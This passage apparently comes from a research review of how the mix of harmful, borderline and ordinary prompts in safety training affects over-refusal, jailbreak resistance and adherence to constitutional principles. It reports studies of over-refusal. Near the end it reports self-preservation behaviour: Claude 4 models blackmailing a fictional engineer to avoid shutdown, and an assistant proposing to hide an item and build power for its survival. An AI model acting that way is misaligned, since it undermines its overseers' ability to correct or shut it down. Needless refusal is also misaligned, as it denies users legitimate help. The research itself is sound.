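| Harmful and attack-styled harmless | 5.1–7.9% | 30–51% | 14–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 20.1% | 14–22% | 5.1% |
| Harmful only | 0.9–1.1% | 90–94% | 44–55% |
| Harmful and attack-styled harmless | 3.4–6.8% | 52–72% | 14–19% |

Adding the harmless prompts raised attack success by 2 to 6 percentage points and removed much of the over-refusal, including on plain prompts that don't resemble jailbreaks. On a second attack test, however, it eliminated most or all of the 8B model's safety gain. The model's attack success rate on that test was 3.2% before training, under 1% after training on harmful prompts alone, and 2.9% or 4.4% with the harmless prompts included.

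Harmful-only training apparently made both models worse at distinguishing real attacks from imitations. Adding harmless prompts seems to have restored some or nearly all of the lost ability, rather than only making the models less cautious, but it did not improve on the original models. These conclusions rest on a rough estimate of the separation, $d'$, that treats every failed attack as a refusal and uses the attack-styled prompts in the same benchmark for comparison. For the 8B model, $d'$ was about 2.0 before training, 1.1 after harmful-only training, and 1.7 to 1.9 with the mixed data. For the 3B model, the values were 1.9, 1.0 and 1.4.

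Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary harmless prompts would have been the wrong remedy for over-refusal, which doesn't occur on prompts that look harmless. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they never mixed ordinary prompts with the harmful ones. They did train a comparison model on ordinary prompts alone, which barely changed its refusals of plain requests. Adding harmless attack-styled prompts also halved the proportion of harmful prompts, and that change could explain part of the improvement.

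The choice of harmful prompts also mattered when the ratio and the harmless prompts were fixed. When the harmful half was the jailbreaks that worked most often, the 8B model refused 49% of attack-styled harmless prompts on one test. When the harmful half was chosen at random, the model refused only 30%, but attacks succeeded more often (7.9% against 5.1%).

### How many borderline prompts are enough?

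*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of harmful and borderline prompts together. Each borderline prompt began as a harmless request, which one model rewrote until a safety classifier flagged it but a separate judge model still rated it harmless. The table shows the share of 500 similar test prompts that the trained model refused.

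| Harmful examples | No borderline examples | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 12.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 12.2% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The researchers settled on 1,200 harmful and 1,200 borderline examples. Adding the borderline examples raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0.85% to 1.10%. Most of the benefit came from the first 600 borderline examples. The difference between 1.4% and 1.8% is two test prompts, so the scan doesn't show that an even split is better than other ratios.

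Without borderline examples, the number of harmful ones hardly affected over-refusal, which stayed between 11.4% and 13.0% as the researchers went from 600 harmful examples to 1,800. The local share was 100% in all those runs.

The low rates in the table were measured on prompts from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, and they don't carry over to other kinds of borderline prompt. On five outside benchmarks, a Llama 3.1 model trained on the final dataset refused between 10.5% and 51.9% of harmless prompts.

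Two further comparisons use datasets of the same size. Li and colleagues picked prompts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They looked for components that were active more often on safety data than on general data, then chose prompts that covered as many of these as possible. When a language model chose the relevant components instead, the Llama model's average over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1%, while unsafe answers stayed at about 4.4%. With Qwen3.5 9B, over-refusal rose only from 15.9% to 18.8%.

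The other comparison used 2,400 random examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset that has its own attack-styled harmless prompts. The Llama model trained on them refused 12% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the one trained on the researchers' dataset refused 35%. But on FalseReject, another set of borderline prompts, the WildJailbreak model refused 52% and the other model 11%. The researchers' data may have done so well there because FalseReject had inspired their rewriting process. A developer who measures over-refusal on only one benchmark could easily pick the wrong harmless data.

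Even a small number of harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones can have a large effect. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. When they trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals and no other examples, the share of XSTest's safe prompts it refused rose from 2% to 74%.

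In a separate comparison with about 32,400 refusals, adding 4,986 harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts reduced refusals of new counterparts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of new harmful prompts fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The addition lowered the overall harmful share by at most 13 percentage points. The study covers one topic and mostly one model. Its training also kept the model's output on harmless prompts close to the original model's, which may have made the counterparts more effective.

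### The same prompts can help more or less

The answers to harmless prompts matter as well as the prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues first used about 5,000 general harmless prompts with answers from an outside dataset. They then kept the prompts almost identical but replaced the answers with ones that Qwen3-8B wrote itself and a classifier checked. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one training setup and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, though the model gave slightly more unsafe answers.

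Adding borderline prompts to the data may not be enough, because refusal spreads between prompts that affect a model's parameters in similar ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked this similarity between 25 harmful and 25 borderline prompts during fine-tuning. It started high and stayed fairly stable, so fine-tuning did little to separate the two kinds, and refusals of both rose together.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, is an extra stage before safety training. It takes 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and trains the model until the two groups produce different activations at a middle layer. The later layers stay frozen. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that

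$$K(x', x) \le c\, h_{x'}^{\top} Q\, h_x + \Delta$$

where $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the activations for the two prompts, $c$ and $Q$ set how strongly similar activations couple them, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. Making the activations less similar lowers this limit on how far refusal can spread.

They compared this with adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data. Every run used 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The refusal rates below are calculated from the reported compliance rates.

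| Base model | Measure | Standard | Borderline prompts added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Refuses OR-Bench | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| | Refuses XSTest | 27% | 25% | 2% |
| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refuses OR-Bench | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| | Refuses XSTest | 34% | 26% | 7% |
| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
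| Llama 3 8B | Refuses OR-Bench | 41% | 41% | 15% |
| | Refuses XSTest | 21% | 16% | 7% |
| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Adding the prompts helped one model on OR-Bench but did not help the other two. The models still refused 16% to 26% of the XSTest prompts, even though these were in their training data. One likely reason is that there were four refusals for every borderline example, so the local share fell only from 100% to 80%. Most of the other studies that added borderline prompts used at least one for every two refusals.

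The contrastive stage got much more out of the same prompts with little or no loss of safety. This looks like better separation of harmful from harmless prompts, not just a more permissive threshold. The stage also slightly reduced general ability, with Llama 3 falling from 56% to 51% on a set of hard science questions.

### Composition or ratio?

For borderline prompts, the kind of harmless prompts in the mix matters more than the overall ratio of harmful to harmless ones. In the vision-language experiment, dropping the related harmless requests changed the overall share of refusals by only three percentage points, but over-refusal rose from low to nearly total on some tests. Making harmless prompts less like the harmful ones also raised over-refusal steeply, with no intended change in the ratio.

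The ratio still matters when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, as the scan of borderline examples showed. Adding general data can also help when there is very little of it, as it did between v2 and v3 of the Manacá model, perhaps because v2 had seen too few ordinary answers to learn to answer by default.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning results from Xue and colleagues support the same conclusion, as does the finding by Kim, Tajwar and colleagues that ambiguous harmless prompts lowered refusals without reducing safety.

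This may also help explain why using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning only partly fixed the exaggerated replies of Anthropic's 2022 assistants. Those prompts were probably mostly ordinary text tasks, so few would have been near the boundary where the assistants went wrong.

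## Which principles take effect when a whole constitution is trained on harmful prompts?

Most experiments on prompt mixes used either one standard for good answers or separate standards for harmful and harmless prompts. In a constitution, many principles compete on the same prompts. Anthropic's 2022 run applied all of its principles to red-team prompts alone, and later projects trained models with other constitutions on similar prompts. These results give some idea of which principles still take effect when a model is trained on such prompts.

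### A constitution written with the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which about 1,000 Americans helped write rules for a chatbot. They resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, though the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules and voted on each other's. The researchers kept the rules with the broadest support and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

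This public constitution and the standard one that Anthropic used for its Claude models share about half of their concepts. The public constitution emphasizes objectivity and accessibility more. More than half of its principles promote good conduct, while the standard one focuses more on discouraging bad conduct.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the harmful prompts and the human labels for helpfulness. Those prompts are a poor fit for some of the public's principles, such as one that favours clear and concise answers. That principle resembles the accessibility principle in the invented example, which supplied only 5% of the signal when every prompt was a red-team prompt.

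| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo), labelled "harmfulness" in the paper's table | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, is set at zero.

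The paper's table labels the second row's score harmfulness, but its text calls it harmlessness and then concludes that people found the standard model slightly more *helpful*. Since raters chose the replies they preferred, a higher score most likely means a more harmless model, which would put the standard model slightly ahead. The gap is small either way. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, and the researchers call the result only just statistically significant.

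The constitutions made more difference on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain that drop. If so, a principle that asks for good conduct can take effect on harmful prompts when some of them touch on its subject. For example, a prompt that invites an insult about disabled people could easily produce two answers, one of which fits the accessibility principle better than the other.

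The models also refused different things. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. The researchers wrote this question and others like it to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how common those differences are. On survey questions about politics, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the standard model's. The researchers believe this is because the public model refused more often, probably due to principles about impartiality.

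Training on harmful prompts therefore didn't erase what was distinctive about the public constitution. It may have weakened some principles, but the similar helpfulness scores are poor evidence of that, because both models learned helpfulness from the same human labels. Huang and colleagues thought tailoring the prompts to the public constitution might have been better, because it would have produced more relevant pairs of answers. They didn't test this, and they didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

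### Winners and losers among 58 principles

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, measured how well models followed each principle separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 11,230 conversations from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. One model learned from choices guided by principles drawn at random from Anthropic's published list of 58. Another used only 15 of those principles, which the researchers selected with a statistical method for finding a small, representative set.

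Both trained models and the original then answered 300 new prompts from the same harmlessness collection. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama 3 8B judged whether a trained model's answers or the original's better fitted the principle. A win rate above 0.5 means the judge chose the trained model's answers more often.

The table shows some of the highest and lowest win rates. Asterisks mark principles that were also in the set of 15.

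| Principle | What it favours | Framing | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression* | The least threatening or aggressive answer | Negative | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Medical caution | Giving no impression of medical authority | Negative | 0.620 | 0.633 |
| Minimal assumptions | The fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | Negative | 0.603 | 0.643 |
| Triple H | The most harmless, helpful and honest answer | Positive | 0.577 | 0.580 |
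| Child-safe content | The answer most appropriate for children | Positive | 0.550 | 0.560 |
| Equality respect | The least racist, sexist or discriminatory answer | Negative | 0.347 | 0.330 |
| Helpful honesty | The most helpful, honest and harmless answer | Positive | 0.337 | 0.320 |
| Universal equality rights* | Clear recognition of a right to equal treatment | Positive | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| Friendly response | A friendly and conscientious answer | Positive | 0.257 | 0.233 |
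| Humanity first* | Humanity's good over the assistant's interests | Positive | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Ethical sensitivity* | Ethical awareness without condescension | Negative | 0.233 | 0.210 |

Negatively framed principles, which describe what an answer should avoid, have eight of the ten highest win rates for the 58-principle model, and positively framed ones have eight of the ten lowest. However, four of the eight negative principles at the top are close variants of a single principle about cultural sensitivity, so the pattern rests on fewer distinct ideas than these counts suggest.

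Before training, the pattern was the opposite. The researchers had Llama 3 8B use 185 principles to choose between answers that people had already compared. Positively framed principles had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models handle clear, specific rules better than abstract aims such as benefiting humanity.

The win rate for all principles together was 0.455, so by this measure, training on the constitution made the model slightly worse at following it overall. The principles with the highest win rates were exceptions to this decline.

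Framing also doesn't explain some individual results. Ethical sensitivity has the lowest win rate despite its negative framing, and child-safe content has a fairly high one despite its positive framing. Both results would make more sense if training had made the answers more guarded. A guarded answer can avoid aggression, medical advice and unsupported assumptions by saying little, and it will usually be suitable for children. But an answer that says little can't easily show friendliness or ethical awareness. The low win rate for equality respect doesn't fit this explanation, since a guarded answer should rarely be racist.

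### Did the harmful prompts choose the winners?

These win rates are roughly what we would expect if harmful prompts strengthened principles about restraint and had little effect on the others. But Kyrychenko and colleagues never varied the mix of harmful and ordinary prompts, so they can't show that the prompts caused the pattern. They also measured the win rates on harmful prompts, and the friendliness principle might have done better on questions about recipes or spreadsheets.

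Comparing the two constitutions indirectly tests whether the losing principles simply needed more examples. Each principle guided an average of about 194 training choices in the set of 58 and about 749 in the set of 15, so if more examples were all they needed, they should have done better in the smaller set. Universal equality rights, humanity first and ethical sensitivity were all in that set, but none of them improved. Medical caution and minimal assumptions both rose slightly, even though they were not in it.

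Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, since the margin of error on each win rate is roughly six percentage points. But the losing principles clearly still lost with extra examples. The two answers in a harmfulness comparison may seldom have differed in the qualities those principles describe, or the judge may have measured those qualities badly.

There is good reason to doubt the judge's reliability. The principles triple H and helpful honesty list the same three qualities in a different order, yet their win rates differ by 24 percentage points. The judge compared answers from the same two models in both cases, so a slight change of wording seems to have changed many of its choices. If wording alone can have this much effect, we can learn little about the trained model from many of the gaps between principles.

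Kyrychenko and colleagues' own check of the judge leaves a similar doubt. They wrote 50 examples, each with a principle, a question, a good answer and a bad one. The judge picked the good answer 90% of the time when given the matching principle, but 77% of the time when given a principle meant for another question. The researchers attribute the 77% to many principles also applying to the other questions. The judge may also have tended to choose whichever answer seemed better in general.

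Their work before training is better evidence that prompts matter. They tested the same 185 principles with the same judge on several types of conversation. On harmlessness conversations, the best principles, including one about human rights and one about personal safety, matched people's choices 61.6% of the time. On helpfulness conversations, the instruction to choose the more helpful response matched them 66.8% of the time. The type of conversation therefore affected which principles best predicted human choices, but this doesn't show which principles would have had the most influence on a model during training.

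The trained models' safety scores also count against a simple story in which harmful prompts produce excessive caution:

| Test | Original model | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resistance to misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |

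Both models were trained only on conversations from a harmlessness dataset, yet they became less prone to exaggerated safety while resisting more misuse. They seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than more likely to refuse or give guarded answers in general.

The answers in the dataset may be part of the reason. The researchers' method chose between existing answers without revising them, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that only a small minority of the preferred answers there were good refusals. A model could therefore train on many harmful prompts without seeing many refusals. Some of the 58 principles also discourage preachy or overreactive answers.

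### The same principles with different questions

Anthropic had already come closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a general instruction to do what is best for humanity could replace a list of specific principles. They wrote nine versions of the general instruction and specific principles against five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

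They trained preference models on different combinations of principles and questions:

| Preference model | Principles | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Specific | Aimed at the five traits |
| Special | General | The same questions and answers as the trait model |
| General | General | 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits |

The trait and special models differ only in their principles. The trait model was somewhat better at detecting the traits it was trained on, so specific principles gave finer control.

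The special and general models were trained with the same principles but on different questions. The general model was consistently better at identifying conventionally harmful answers in a test of 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was worse. This is fairly direct evidence that prompts affect what a model learns from a constitution. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the ratio of harmful to ordinary prompts, because both sets of questions were about an AI's motives and attitudes.

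Neither set contained the usual red-team prompts, yet the largest general model, with 175 billion parameters, identified harmful answers better than a preference model of the same size trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A broad principle can therefore take effect well beyond the kinds of prompts used to teach it, at least in a large model. But the effect varies by subject. The models trained on general principles preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time when the question concerned an AI's insistence on its own identity. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this subject is less connected to humanity's good.

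Preference models also learned the traits better from answers written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model than from those written by a 175-billion-parameter one, even when the questions, principles and feedback model were the same. The researchers suspect the smaller model's answers were more varied. This supports the argument that a principle has more influence when the two answers being compared are clearly different.

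### Ordinary prompts at the wrong stage

Kundu and colleagues then trained three assistants by reinforcement learning, using identical prompts. Half were helpfulness prompts, a quarter were red-team prompts and a quarter were about AI traits. Only the preference models differed:

| Assistant | AI-labelled comparisons | Human helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| General principles only | 97,706 on AI traits, under the general principles | None |
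| General principles with helpfulness | The same 97,706 | 97,706 |
| Regular constitutional AI | 97,706 on red-team prompts, under the 2022 principles | 97,706 |

The first assistant became steadily less helpful and, after about 250 training steps, somewhat evasive. When asked what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, it said it was not designed to advise on such matters and recommended asking human experts. The second assistant avoided this evasiveness, and crowdworkers rated it about as helpful as the regular one.

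Ordinary requests made up half of the reinforcement-learning prompts for all three assistants, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep the first one helpful when its preference model had never learned what people consider a helpful answer. This is evidence about which training stage matters, but the added comparisons included human labels as well as ordinary prompts, so it is unclear whether applying the constitution to those same prompts would have worked as well.

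The regular assistant had the opposite gap. Its reinforcement learning included questions about AI traits, but its preference model wasn't trained on comparisons aimed at them. When asked about its survival, the assistant suggested hiding the essential item and building its own power to deter others. Its principles also differed, so the missing comparisons may not be the only cause of this answer.

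The training questions may also have taught the other two assistants to withhold opinions, which the constitution never required. Both declined to express a preference on nearly every subject tested, including politics and religion. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to the general principles, but none of those principles mentions either subject. The questions repeatedly asked an AI about its desires and sense of self, and a model that learns to deny having desires may go on to deny having opinions.

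Anthropic later combined the two approaches in its 2026 constitution for Claude. The constitution relies mainly on broad principles with explanations, so that the model can apply them in new situations, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

### Choosing principles to fit the answer

Randomly drawn principles can fit an answer badly, as they sometimes did in the 2022 run. In a later case, a model gave advice on stealing a phone and then had to critique that advice for gender bias. It revised the wording but still explained how to steal the phone.

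In a small experiment meant to avoid this, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters listed the problems in each of its answers, such as being illegal or insensitive, and the procedure then favoured principles that addressed them. But the model listed none for about 60% of its answers to red-team prompts. So even a training set made up entirely of red-team prompts can give harm principles less to correct than one might expect.

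One version of the experiment discarded the answers with no listed problem, while a mixed version kept them and chose principles for them at random. The table shows how both versions compared with ordinary random selection once all training was complete.

| Method | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Harmful replies avoided under a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random principles | 6.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Chosen by context, others discarded | 5.8 | 4 of 10 |
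| Chosen by context, others kept | 6.2 | 10 of 10 |

The version that discarded prompts did worst, but that could be because it lost about 1,800 of its 3,000 red-team prompts. The mixed version's small lead in helpfulness is weak evidence for choosing principles by context, and ten test prompts are too few to compare its safety with that of random selection.

### Situations the training mix did not cover

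A training mix can have a sensible ratio of harmful to ordinary prompts and still leave out whole kinds of situations. For example, Claude 4's safety training was mostly chat without tools. In tests where Claude 4 models acted on their own and could use email, they sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: that safety training had rewarded such behaviour, that other training had generalized badly, or that safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. They think that where safety training was missing, the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters from ordinary text, including science fiction.

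In one experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the reinforcement-learning environments. The original environments mostly contained a harmful request or jailbreak attempt, with little or no system prompt. The model never needed the tools, and the user's message stayed the same. Adding the changed environments to the mix still made the model improve somewhat faster on tests that tempt it to misbehave. The gain must have come from variety, because the requests were no more or less harmful than before.

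Another experiment, which used the dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas, suggests that rewriting the answers mattered more than improving the prompts. When the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting each answer to fit the constitution, the resulting model misbehaved in 19% of tests. When they instead skipped the step that improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method.

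The same post shows that a constitution can take effect without being applied to prompts. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

### More caution without harmful requests

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found in *Constitutional adapters* that teaching a model a constitution can make it refuse more even without harmful prompts, so these prompts are not the only reason that harm avoidance comes to dominate. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution. In these documents, an AI gives advice on difficult situations or appears as a character in a story. None of them contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

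The researchers made a second set in nearly the same way from a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical principles. They then trained small add-ons for existing models on each set. Some add-ons adjusted a model's parameters, and others adjusted its internal activity as it ran. In the main version, they subtracted the add-on trained on the handbook from the one trained on the constitution to remove their shared effects.

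On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this main version raised the rate of successful defence against attacks spread over several messages by about 30 percentage points. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The constitution's content can therefore make a model more cautious even when no training prompt asks for anything harmful.

The rise in refusals should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, the add-on trained on the handbook sharply reduced refusals when used alone, so subtracting it would tend to increase them. Second, the researchers designed each scenario in the constitution-based documents to put pressure on a principle, so these weren't ordinary requests.

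### The comparison that is still missing

A direct test would keep the constitution fixed, vary the ratio of harmful to ordinary prompts that the feedback model judges, and measure adherence to each principle. No published study appears to have done this, although work that uses different terms could be easy to miss.

Kundu and colleagues come nearest to testing the effect of the prompt mix by training models on different questions with the same principles, but they didn't compare harmful questions with ordinary ones. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead varies the principles, pairing its training prompts with constitutions sampled from a large pool, then tests the model on principles and subjects it hasn't seen. This should discourage a model from relying on one fixed list, but it doesn't show how a given list would fare under different mixes of harmful and ordinary prompts.

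*Reflect* (2026) measures adherence to each principle in a constitution by having GPT-4.1 score every answer from 1 to 5 on each one, counting a score of 1 or 2 as a violation. One of its evaluations uses 500 prompts from HH-RLHF and a constitution of ten principles. These scores can show whether an answer violates a principle, while a win rate against another model shows only which of two answers fits it better.
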